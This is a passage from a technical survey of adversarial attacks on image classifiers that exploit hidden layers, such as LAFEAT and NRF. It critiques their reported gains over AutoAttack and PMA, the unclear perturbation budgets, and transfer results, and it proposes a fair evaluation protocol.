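| Rescaled loss | 0 | 4 |
| Shrinking steps | 1 | 5 |
| Targeted runs | 2 | 7 |
| Rescaled loss and shrinking steps | 5 | 8 |
| Rescaled loss and targeted runs | 2 | 7 |
| Shrinking steps and targeted runs | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Adding the hidden layer helps in every row. Yu and colleagues also report that adding the hidden layer lowered average accuracy more than adding any other component, whichever components were already present. But the attack that beat AutoAttack on nine of the 14 defences used no hidden layer, so beating AutoAttack is not by itself evidence that hidden layers help.

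The comparison also favours the attack that uses a hidden layer, because that attack includes a search over β. The output-only attack has no β to search, so it made fewer attempts on each image unless Yu and colleagues gave it extra restarts. It would be fairer to compare ten values of β with ten restarts of the output-only attack.

A smaller test in the same paper measured how much the hidden layer contributed to LAFEAT on two adversarially trained networks. On the first, which had standard adversarial training, accuracy was 47.06% under PGD with 100 iterations, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the hidden layer, and 41.05% under the full attack. The hidden layer therefore contributed 0.16 of the 6.01 percentage points by which LAFEAT beat PGD, and the output-side components contributed the rest. On the second network, which had also been trained against attacks on its hidden layers, the hidden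 layer contributed 0.24 points.

On four defences, LAFEAT needed between 4 and 160 iterations to beat the result APGD with the DLR loss reached after ten restarts of 100 iterations each. For TRADES, it needed 15. Yu and colleagues attribute this speed to the hidden layer, but their loss and step schedule also differ from APGD's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speed comes from the hidden layer.

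Yu and colleagues used LAFEAT to attack models from the HYDRA defence, whose developers had set up to 99% of the weights to zero. Accuracy under LAFEAT was 3.26 points below the reported figure for the uncompressed model and 4.57 points below it for the most compressed one. The reported figures came from PGD, so the growing gap could mean either that compression makes hidden layers more vulnerable or that it makes plain PGD a worse test.

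Yu, Gao and Xu (2024) published a journal successor, *LAFIT*, which they present as an efficient and reliable way to evaluate defences using latent features. All the scores above are from the 2021 version.

### The clustering explanation

If reading a hidden layer does help an attack, adversarial training must leave weaknesses that attacks on the output tend to miss. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for these weaknesses by measuring how well each layer separates the classes.

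For every layer, they averaged the activations of each class's training images to get one centre per class. They then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre and called the share of correct assignments the layer's clustering accuracy. The printed formula selects the farthest centre, which must be a mistake. On adversarially trained networks, clustering accuracy rises with depth until it roughly equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

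Jin and colleagues connect this to the information bottleneck. For a network without noise, the activations T follow entirely from the image, and the bottleneck loss reduces to

(1 − γ) H(T) + γ H(T | Y)

H stands for entropy, and γ sets how much the loss rewards information about the label Y. If γ is greater than 1, the loss is smallest when the layer maps each class to its own single point. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real training doesn't strictly minimise this loss, so the argument makes clustering plausible but doesn't prove it.

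Under 100 iterations of PGD, the clustering accuracy of the deep layers fell to about the same level as the network's accuracy. LAFEAT caused the network to make more mistakes than PGD did, but the clustering accuracy stayed higher. It also moved the last convolutional layer's activations less on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training covers only perturbations that raise the cross-entropy at the output, and that LAFEAT finds perturbations in a blind zone that this training doesn't cover.

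The paper does not test a simpler explanation, which is that the two attacks stop at different points. LAFEAT stops as soon as the network's answer is wrong, while PGD normally keeps raising the loss until its last iteration. Even if both attacks moved images in the same direction, LAFEAT would shift the activations less, because it stops at the decision boundary, and would leave them closer to the correct class's centre. Stopping PGD at its first success and measuring the layers again would show whether a blind zone is needed to explain the difference.

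The accuracies in the same paper seem to support LAFEAT more strongly than the 2021 results do. The table gives these accuracies, in per cent, for four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 38.75 | 38.02 | 37.05 |
| TRADES | 44.88 | 43.38 | 42.02 |
| MART | 44.68 | 44.36 | 40.14 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 47.07 | 47.36 | 46.14 |

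Here, LAFEAT beats AutoAttack by 0.97 to 4.22 points, and by 1.53 to 3.44 points on four larger WRN-28-10 networks. The networks differ from those Yu and colleagues attacked, but AutoAttack may also have been weaker than usual. In the last row, it left more images correctly classified than plain PGD did, which would be odd for the full ensemble. Jin and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a set of surrogate losses with an adaptive step size, which fits its two APGD attacks but not FAB or Square Attack. If they ran only the two APGD attacks, the gap is weak evidence that using hidden layers makes an attack stronger.

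They also trained six networks with their own defence, which pulls activations towards their class centres. On five of these networks, LAFEAT was weaker than AutoAttack by up to 3.26 points, so a tester who ran only LAFEAT would have overestimated the robustness of those five.

### Moving the activations directly

An attacker can also use a hidden layer without training a classifier on it. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) introduced a white-box attack of this kind, the Latent Attack, two years before LAFEAT. It works within an L∞ budget and performs about as well as PGD on several datasets. LAFEAT's novelty is the trained classifier. Yu and colleagues list the Latent Attack among earlier work and say LAFEAT differs by being a white-box L∞ attack, but the Latent Attack is one too.

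An older method, by Sabour and colleagues, makes one image's activations match another's. In the form that *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives, the attacker picks a guide image x_g from another class and solves

min over x′ of ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_g)‖², with ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

The attacker supplies a guide image and a layer but no target label. If the altered image's activations at that layer match the guide's closely enough, the rest of the network must produce similar output for both images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that when Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the matched activations, the reconstructions resembled the guide.

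This method targets the attacked model, but its objective is stricter than a robustness test needs. The squared distance weights all activations equally, including those with no effect on the label, so the attack can use much of its budget on changes that don't help. Its results also depend on the guide, and a poor choice could make a fragile model look robust.

The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) doesn't need a guide. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, found that images altered by ordinary attacks keep much of their original content in the deep layers, even after the label has changed. Their attack tries to destroy that content by weakening the activations that were strong and strengthening those that were weak. At each position in a layer, let m be the average activation across channels on the clean image. The attack raises

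log ‖activations that started below m‖ − log ‖activations that started above m‖

summed over every nonlinear layer. Suppose four channels have activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0 at some position. Their average is 2, so the strong pair has length 5 and the weak pair has length 1, which gives log(1/5), or −1.6. If the attack changes the activations to 2, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, both pairs have length 2.5 and the score rises to 0.

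Ganeshan and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the inputs to the final classification layer, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. On ResNet-152, the distance was 0.81 for FDA and 0.37 to 0.60 for three versions of PGD with the same budget and number of iterations. FDA's advantage was much smaller on Inception-v3, where the distance was 0.55 for FDA and at most 0.51 for PGD.

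FDA also targets the model whose layers it reads. Ganeshan and colleagues report that it beat PGD in this setting, even on adversarially trained networks, but they published it before AutoAttack existed. Its objective uses neither the correct label nor the model's output. It treats every strong activation as evidence for the current prediction, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. Robust accuracy doesn't count disruption that leaves the label unchanged, so FDA makes most sense when another program will reuse the network's features, for example to write captions. Ganeshan and colleagues tested it on captioning and found it effective without access to the captioning model.

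In *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, Čermák and Adam (2021) also change hidden activations, but in an image generator instead of the classifier. This produces visible changes in the image, such as a longer beak.

### Attacks designed to transfer

Many attacks on intermediate layers aim instead for transfer. The attacker uses a source model to compute an altered image that is meant to also fool a target model whose weights are unknown. The output layer is a poor guide for this because it reflects details of the source model that the target may not share.

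The transfer attack most similar to LAFEAT is the Feature Distribution Attack, also abbreviated FDA. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) trains auxiliary models to estimate how likely a layer's activations are to come from each class, then perturbs the input to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), one version adds the output's cross-entropy to the objective. That version combined hidden-layer and output scores a year before LAFEAT, but its purpose was to fool other models.

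The Intermediate Level Attack starts from an existing adversarial example x′ and looks for a new image x″ that disturbs a chosen layer further in the same direction. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, maximise

(f_l(x″) − f_l(x)) · (f_l(x′) − f_l(x))

The dot product grows when the new shift in activations is longer or closer in direction to the old one. The budget limits only how far the pixels can move, not the activations. A second version of the objective scores length and direction separately and lets the attacker choose how much weight each gets.

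Huang and colleagues compared 20 iterations of a momentum attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 with ten iterations of that attack followed by ten of their own. GoogLeNet, another CIFAR-10 classifier, had an accuracy of 45.1% under the momentum attack alone and 37.7% under the combined attack. ResNet-18's accuracy was 5.7% under the momentum attack and 11.3% under the combined attack, so the combined attack was weaker on the model it was computed on. When it disturbed a later layer instead, ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to 2.3%.

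The best layer for transfer is therefore not always the best for a white-box test. When Huang and colleagues used the best layer for each of the four source models, all four were more vulnerable to the refined attack than to the momentum attack alone. But these models had no defence, and the comparison doesn't include AutoAttack.

Other transfer attacks weight the activations by how much they contribute to the decision. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), from *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021), calculates a weight w_j for each activation and solves

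min over x′ of Σ_j w_j · f_l(x′)_j

The weight is the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the activation, averaged over many copies of the image, each randomly altered to distort details but keep the overall structure. Gradients that reflect a quirk of the source model should vary from copy to copy and cancel out in the average, leaving those on the object itself.

Under FIA's formula, if the attacker replaced the averaged gradient with the plain gradient and recomputed it at every step, the chain rule would make each step identical to one that lowers the correct class's logit. FIA is therefore a direct attempt to weight activations better than the chain rule does.

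Neuron Attribution-based Attacks (NAA) use a different weight. NAA gradually changes a blank reference image into the real one, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the activation's values on the two images. The attack lowers the contributions that support the correct class and raises those that count against it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) compares the methods on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed when the attacker computes the adversarial images on Inception-v3. MIM is an output-only attack with momentum, and FDA is the Feature Disruptive Attack.

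| Attack | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0 | 41.1 | 22.9 |
| FDA | 81.3 | 42.9 | 19.3 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.2 | 53.3 |
| NAA | 98.1 | 85.0 | 61.5 |

Using their own weights instead of the chain rule's, FIA and NAA transfer to unknown models about twice as well as MIM, but they are slightly worse on the source model. This is only a weak test of white-box strength, since the source model has no defence and MIM already has a 100% success rate on it. But the comparison does show that a high transfer rate is no reason to expect a lower robust accuracy in a white-box test.

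*DANAA* (2023) modifies NAA by replacing the straight path from the reference image with a curved one. It reports an average improvement of 7.1% over the next-best method, again for transfer attacks.

### A bottleneck on the perturbation

The information bottleneck, which Kim and colleagues use to sort channels, also appears in a transfer attack. Qi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Information Bottleneck Constraints*, use it to limit how much the perturbation depends on the image. Their attack, IBTA, minimises

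classification loss for the attack + I(E; X | Y)

E is the perturbation, X is the original image, and Y is the label used in the attack. The second term is the information the perturbation carries about the particular image once the label is known. Qi and colleagues reason that a perturbation with little of this information must rely on patterns common to the whole class, and that different models are likely to share those patterns.

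Nobody can compute the information term directly, so they replace it with a quantity that is never larger, the information that the model's output Z carries about the image:

I(E; X | Y) ≥ I(Z; X | Y)

This is a lower bound, so minimizing it does not guarantee that the true value is small. An attacker needs to minimize an upper bound, as Alemi and colleagues did in the original derivation. Qi and colleagues estimated the information term separately on ten ImageNet classes and found that it fell, but their estimator also gives a lower bound.

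IBTA's loss is simpler than its theory. IBTA makes a second copy of the image with a little random noise, adds the same perturbation to both copies, and penalises differences between the two predictions, but it never compares different photographs. FIA averages over altered copies for a similar purpose, so IBTA's gains may come from resistance to small changes in the image rather than from limiting information.

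Those gains are modest. With ResNet-50 as the source and 20 steps, IBTA raised the average transfer rate of MIM from 81.67% to 84.60%. MIM already had a 100% success rate on ResNet-50 without IBTA, so this comparison can't show whether IBTA strengthens white-box attacks. IBTA shares the bottleneck with the NRF attack, but it is an output-only attack under the definition used here because its Z is the model's final prediction and it reads no hidden layer.

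### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) extends importance weighting from object classifiers to detectors that distinguish generated pictures from photographs. It calculates the weights from the detector's middle layers and reports that repeating this calculation during the attack makes the weights depend more and more on the source model. This dependence is a drawback for transfer to other models, but it would not matter in a white-box test, where the source model is the one under attack.

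Another approach measures how much each layer contributes to a network's vulnerability without building an attack on it. Earlier work treated the first layers as a fixed source of features and calculated the best robust accuracy that any later classifier could reach with them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (2026) points out that this measure counts a layer as perfectly robust if it maps different images to different activations, however badly it arranges the features, because a later layer could in principle undo the mapping.

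Most intermediate layers of a convolutional network have more activations than the image has values, so the older measure gives no information about them. The new work extends the measure to these layers. A tester could use such a measure to choose where to place LAFEAT's extra classifier, and compare that choice with the block selected using the trial attacks.

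## Comparing the attacks on equal terms

Kim and colleagues report that an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 has 49.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 17.1% under the NRF attack. On defences of similar strength, LAFEAT beat AutoAttack by a fraction of a point. NRF's lead of almost 33 points is either a major discovery or a sign that the two attacks ran under different conditions.

### The published comparison

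The comparison uses the same 18 models as the tests that raised and lowered the gradients. Kim and colleagues trained them all with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The table gives accuracies as percentages. It leaves out FGSM and BIM, an iterated form of FGSM, because both were weaker than PGD on every model.

| Network | Data | Training | Clean | PGD | FAB | "AutoAttack" | Carlini–Wagner | NRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
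| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 79.7 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 27.4 |
| | | TRADES | 78.2 | 50.9 | 46.3 | 49.5 | 43.0 | 31.2 |
| | | MART | 73.5 | 51.7 | 45.1 | 50.6 | 42.2 | 31.4 |
| | SVHN | ordinary | 90.4 | 48.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 33.3 | 12.6 |
| | | TRADES | 90.4 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 44.8 | 14.3 |
| | | MART | 90.5 | 57.8 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 46.4 | 16.1 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | ordinary | 34.0 | 16.1 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
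| | | TRADES | 38.7 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| | | MART | 38.4 | 19.1 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 14.1 | 9.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 82.6 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 17.1 |
| | | TRADES | 83.0 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 52.4 | 46.7 | 26.8 |
| | | MART | 83.4 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 19.6 |
| | SVHN | ordinary | 93.5 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 40.7 | 13.4 |
| | | TRADES | 93.9 | 60.4 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 42.0 | 10.1 |
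| | | MART | 94.1 | 61.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 42.3 | 8.1 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | ordinary | 43.1 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| | | TRADES | 47.2 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 24.4 | 17.4 | 9.6 |
| | | MART | 48.5 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 9.9 |

NRF leaves the lowest accuracy in every row. On average it is 25.1 points below the AutoAttack column and 18.1 points below Carlini–Wagner.

Kim and colleagues give FGSM, BIM, PGD, FAB and AutoAttack an L∞ budget of 0.03, but give Carlini–Wagner and NRF an "L2 distance metric of 0.01". An L2 limit and an L∞ limit allow different sets of images, so the two accuracies are not comparable. The numbers behind them are also unclear.

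### Four meanings of 0.01

If an L∞ attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, the change has an L2 length of 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. The figure of 0.01 could be the L2 length, the sum of the squared changes, their mean, or the square root of that mean.

| If 0.01 is the | L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 | L∞ change with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|---|
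| length | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| sum of squared changes | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| root mean square | 0.55 | 2.6 | 0.013 |
| mean of squared changes | 5.5 | 25.5 | 0.13 |

The last column is a rough calculation that is not in the paper. To first order, a change of Euclidean length r can raise a wrong class's lead by up to r times the length of the lead's gradient. Changing every value by s can raise it by up to s times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the 3,072 entries look roughly like draws from a normal distribution, that sum is about 44 times the gradient's length, so an L∞ change of r/44 has about the same effect as a change of length r.

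If 0.01 is the length, no pixel value can move by more than 0.01, so every NRF success would also fit the L∞ budget of 0.03. The WRN-28-10 would then have a true L∞ robust accuracy of at most 17.1%, and PGD and FAB would both have missed adversarial examples for about a third of the test set. That is nearly impossible, because steps of 0.0002 should have been enough to find most of them. If 0.01 is the sum of squares, the conclusion is nearly the same, since an L∞ attack could get a similar effect with less than a tenth of its budget.

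With the root mean square, NRF would still have the tighter limit on a typical gradient, and its result would be remarkable but plausible, because an L2 attack can concentrate its whole budget on the few pixels that matter most, and training against L∞ attacks doesn't specifically prepare a network for that. With the mean of the squares, NRF could make changes more than three times as long as the L∞ attacks could, so its lead over them would not be evidence about hidden layers.

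SVHN images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images. Tiny-ImageNet images have 12,288 values, which doubles the L∞ length to 3.33 and doubles the lengths in the last two rows, but not those in the first two.

### What attack code does with the distance

The quickest way to settle this is to read the program that produced the table and look for the line that measures the change. Based on standard code, a fifth possibility is that there was no limit.

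The Torchattacks library offers four settings for Carlini–Wagner: c, κ, the number of steps and the learning rate. Kim and colleagues list the same four, with values of 0.1, 0, 200 and 0.1. None of them caps the size of the change. The library adds the sum of the squared changes to the loss and keeps the smallest successful change it finds, however large. This is only a hint, because the library's code isn't the code of the NRF attack.

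A small choice in such code can also lead to the loosest interpretation of the 0.01 limit. PyTorch's squared-error function returns a mean by default, but Torchattacks turns off the averaging and sums the squares for each image. Someone who kept the default and compared the mean with 0.01 would allow perturbations with a length of up to 5.5.

Without a cap, only the loss limits the size of the change, and the limit differs between the two attacks. (This argument isn't in the paper either.) Leaving the image unchanged gives a Carlini–Wagner loss of c times the correct class's lead. An exact minimum can't have a higher loss, so ‖δ‖₂ can't exceed that amount, which is less than 0.1 if c is 0.1 and the scores are probabilities. For NRF, the limit is the same amount plus any improvement in the gradient term since the start, so NRF can make a larger change with the same settings.

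However, the optimiser may not get near the minimum. Adam's first step moves each entry of w by about 0.1, which changes a mid-grey pixel value by 0.05 and exceeds the L∞ budget. On an image whose pixel values are spread evenly from black to white, the step has an L2 length of about 2.0. Later steps should shrink the change, but checking this requires a record of the final lengths.

### The AutoAttack column

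FAB is one of AutoAttack's components, so a model's accuracy under AutoAttack should not exceed its accuracy under FAB at the same budget. In the table, it is higher under AutoAttack for 14 of the 18 models. The difference is 1.1 points on the first model (42.0% under AutoAttack, 40.9% under FAB) and reaches 7.2 points on the WRN-28-10 trained with MART on Tiny-ImageNet.

The ensemble uses a targeted version of FAB, so its results may differ slightly from those of a separate FAB run. But a gap of seven points is too large for that alone to explain, especially since the ensemble also includes a targeted APGD attack and a black-box attack.

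The simpler and most likely explanation is that "AutoAttack" here means a single APGD run. For AutoAttack and FAB together, Kim and colleagues list 100 iterations, ρ = 0.75 and three constants that belong to FAB. In Torchattacks, ρ controls when APGD reduces its step size, and 0.75 is the default. They list no number of queries for Square Attack. The AutoAttack results are also within 2.7 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 and within one point on Tiny-ImageNet, as expected from APGD with cross-entropy loss. The tests by Jin and colleagues raised the same suspicion.

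A tester can check a paper's "AutoAttack" figure by comparing it with the figure for any component the paper also reports. If a component's robust accuracy is clearly lower at the same budget, the ensemble did not run in full.

### NRF against Carlini–Wagner

Carlini–Wagner has the same nominal limit as NRF but doesn't use hidden layers. Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner is lower than in the AutoAttack column for all 18 models, and 13 to 15 points lower for the three WRN-28-10 models trained on SVHN. So part of NRF's lead over the L∞ attacks doesn't come from targeting non-robust channels. Plain Carlini–Wagner accounts for 7.0 points of the average 25.1-point lead.

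Only the other 18.1 points of the result could hold up. The gap between Carlini–Wagner and NRF ranges from 4.9 points on a Tiny-ImageNet model to 34.2 on an SVHN model. Kim and colleagues say they gave both attacks the same settings to make the test fair. If the same cap limited the size of both attacks' changes, adding the channels' gradient made the attack much stronger, but if there was no cap, NRF may simply have made larger changes.

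The Carlini–Wagner baseline was probably also weak. Its results depend heavily on c, and the original attack searches for a suitable c for each image, but Torchattacks omits that search to save time. According to its documentation, small values of c seldom produce adversarial images, and the recommended value is about 1, ten times the value in this test. Since the NRF term acts much like a larger c when two classes dominate, a search over c is the most important control here.

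Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the NRF results. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) uses a similar name, NRF-PGD, for a different attack, so its results neither support nor contradict the 17.1% figure. NRF-PGD takes its non-robust features from a separately trained ordinary network, not from a mask on the channels of the model under attack, and it aims at chosen target classes. Against an ordinary classifier, it succeeded on 54% to 80% of attempts, depending on the pair of classes, while a version using an adversarially trained network's features succeeded on 1% to 11%.

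### How far output-only attacks have come

Output-only attacks have become stronger and faster since 2021, which raises the standard a new layer attack has to meet. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that learns good starting points from its earlier successes against the same model and gradually drops images that are hard to attack. On nearly 50 defences, the attack lowered accuracy more than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations on average.

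Two of those defences also appear in the LAFEAT comparison. Liu and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 36.31% on feature scattering and 36.21% on adversarial interpolation, while the lighter version of LAFEAT reduced it to 36.02% and 35.24%. An attack with no access to hidden layers therefore achieved about half of LAFEAT's improvement over AutoAttack on the first model and a fifth on the second. LAFEAT is still stronger on both, though its output-side components may explain some of the difference.

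The most useful newer baseline is the probability margin attack (PMA) of Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. It maximises

m = p_max − p_y

where p_y is the correct class's probability and p_max the highest probability of any wrong class. This is the Carlini–Wagner margin with probabilities in place of logits. If NRF's base loss also used probabilities, as its results suggest, then PMA and NRF share the same output-only core.

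The classifier gave the earlier image probabilities of 0.6 for the correct class A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The table shows the push that each of three losses gives to that image's logits.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Logit margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability margin | −0.42 | +0.39 | +0.03 |

Cross-entropy puts a quarter of its upward push on C, a class that is unlikely to win, while the logit margin puts none there. The probability margin falls between the two, and its push on C shrinks as B's probability approaches A's. The attack can therefore push up several classes early on and concentrate on one near the end.

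PMA takes 100 sign steps from a random start. The recommended version uses a single start, and its first 25 steps only lower p_y. A sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and the gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so this stage is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy PGD. The paper doesn't state this equivalence, but it follows from the formulas. The other 75 steps use the full margin. In each stage, the step size falls from 2ε to nearly zero along a cosine curve.

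Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the best models on RobustBench, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They also tested PMA+, which combines PMA with targeted APGD, and measured the worst case over PMA and 16 other attacks. The table gives robust accuracies for four of the CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack | PMA+ | All 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
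| RWRN-70-16 | 73.98 | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.05 | 71.00 |
| Mixture of classifiers | 74.96 | 68.43 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 67.07 |
| WRN-28-10 | 70.65 | 67.72 | 67.75 | 67.63 | 67.57 |
| WRN-106-16 | 67.64 | 64.69 | 64.68 | 64.60 | 64.52 |

On all 29 models, robust accuracy under PMA is at most 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack, and PMA takes about 3% as long to run. PMA+ takes about a quarter as long as AutoAttack and gives lower robust accuracy on every model, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. PGD with rescaled cross-entropy, recommended earlier as a baseline, comes within 0.53 points of PMA on all ten CIFAR-10 models. But it is almost four points worse than PMA on one ImageNet model that mixes two classifiers, which is a good reason to run both.

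Together, the 17 attacks lowered accuracy to 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure on the mixture and at most 0.18 points below it on the other nine CIFAR-10 models. On RWRN-70-16, the last ten attacks broke no additional images. All 17 attacks are output-only. Xie and colleagues mention LAFEAT but didn't test it, so we can't tell from this study what using a hidden layer would add. Still, if AutoAttack at full strength is usually within a fifth of a point of everything else people have tried, a 33-point improvement at the same budget would need very strong evidence.

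In one of their smaller comparisons, PMA beat the adaptive attack of Liu and colleagues at 100 steps on all seven models tested. However, two different models have identical entries for both rival attacks, which looks like a copying mistake. On the other five, PMA's lead is 0.5 to 1.4 points. The adaptive attack was built to learn from longer runs, so a limit of 100 steps may not suit it.

### A million images

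Speed matters because it allows larger tests. Xie and colleagues assembled CC1M, a set of a million web images, by removing broken links, icons and statistical outliers from a captioned collection. The images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the model's original prediction. By this measure, which they call relative robustness, the scores of the five leading ImageNet models fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on CC1M.

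They attribute the drop to evaluation size, but this is unlikely to be the cause, since a random sample of 10,000 images gave equally low figures. Many web photographs show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, and a model's prediction is easy to change when it is only a guess. The choice of images can change an attack's score by 40 points, far more than the choice between good attacks.

On that sample, AutoAttack's result was 0.10 to 0.76 points lower than PMA's. On one model, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds and PMA took 718. If these times are for the 10,000 images, the full million would take AutoAttack about 26 days per model and PMA about 20 hours.

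### Running a fair test

The NRF attack has no fixed budget in its printed form, so it needs a small change before anyone can compare it with PMA. This version is a proposal and comes from neither paper:

maximise m + λ ‖i_nr · ∂m/∂Z̄‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The projection replaces the ‖δ‖₂ penalty, and c drops out because it multiplied both remaining terms. Setting λ = 1 keeps the original attack's weighting, while λ = 0 gives PGD with the probability margin. The two runs differ only in whether the loss includes the hidden-layer term.

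The NRF attack and PMA should both use sign steps. Xie and colleagues also ran PMA with Adam, the optimiser used in NRF and Carlini–Wagner. At the same budget and number of steps, the Adam version left six models 2.3 to 6.5 points more accurate than the sign-step version did. An NRF attack that kept Adam could therefore do worse than PMA just because of its optimiser.

The test itself could go like this:

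1. Fix one norm and one ε. Measure every altered image after the attack, at the precision the classifier receives, and count a success only if the change is within the budget.
2. Use the same images for every attack, preferably the whole test set. Count images that the model already mislabels as failures for all of them.
3. Give each attack the same computation. An NRF step takes about three times as much as a PGD step if the cut is near the input, so 100 NRF steps entitle the baseline to 300. At the last convolutional layer the two are nearly equal.
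4. Charge preparation and tuning to the attack that needs them. This includes fitting masks, training extra classifiers and trying several values of λ or β.
5. Let the baseline spend its share sensibly. With 100 steps in total, PMA did better with one long run than with five short ones, by 0.2 to 0.5 points.
6. Store the outcome for each image and take the worst case over all output-only attacks. Then add the layer attack and count the images that only it breaks.

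The count in the last step is the number to report. An invented example with 10,000 test images shows why comparing accuracies directly is not enough.

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 5,000 |
| PMA+ | 4,990 |
| Both together | 4,982 |
| Layer attack alone | 4,995 |
| Both, plus the layer attack | 4,967 |
| Both, plus output-only runs with the same computation as the layer attack | 4,976 |

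Used alone, the layer attack is weaker than PMA+, but it breaks 15 images that the output-only attacks missed. More output-only runs would have broken six of the missed images, so attacking the hidden layer adds about nine, or 0.09 points. A different layer attack could beat PMA+ and still break only images that a few more output-only restarts would also break.

Each of those 15 images is a real failure of the model. It is less certain that the layer attack is the better tool, because a new random seed could change such small counts. The tester should repeat the last two rows with several seeds. A subset of 1,000 images would be too small for this, because the gain over AutoAttack that Yu and colleagues found on the strongest defences would amount to only one or two images.

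For attacks that minimise the size of the change instead of staying within a budget, a curve is better than a single accuracy figure. The tester records the smallest successful change for each image and plots the share of images still classified correctly at every ε. If Kim and colleagues had published such a curve for Carlini–Wagner and NRF, readers could have picked a budget themselves, and the meaning of 0.01 would not matter.

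## Do the attacks exploit features of the data or quirks of one model?

What a developer should do about an attack depends on why it succeeded. If the attack used a brittle pattern that predicts the label across the whole dataset, other networks trained on that data probably rely on the same pattern. The altered image may then fool them too, and retraining from new starting weights won't help. If the attack used a quirk of one set of weights, the altered image can fool only that model, and better training might remove the weakness.

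An attack through a hidden layer could exploit features of the data or quirks of the attacked model. We can't tell which from its success on that model alone, so each test below also uses something else, such as other networks, new training runs or random changes to the image.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that work on one network and almost no other. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and lowered a combined loss instead:

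L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

Here f is the attacked network, the f_i are the other ten, and y is the correct label. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack.

He also used these images to repeat the harder version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which the new label is always the next class. The budgets were 8/255 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2. The figures are percentages.

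| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network into the same class | After relabelling: accuracy on correct labels | After relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Combined loss, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Combined loss, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Images made with the combined loss fool the attacked network almost as often as PGD images do, but they rarely fool other networks, and training a network on them doesn't help it classify the real test set. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD exploits features of the data, but that adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one model, which he calls bugs, are also abundant.

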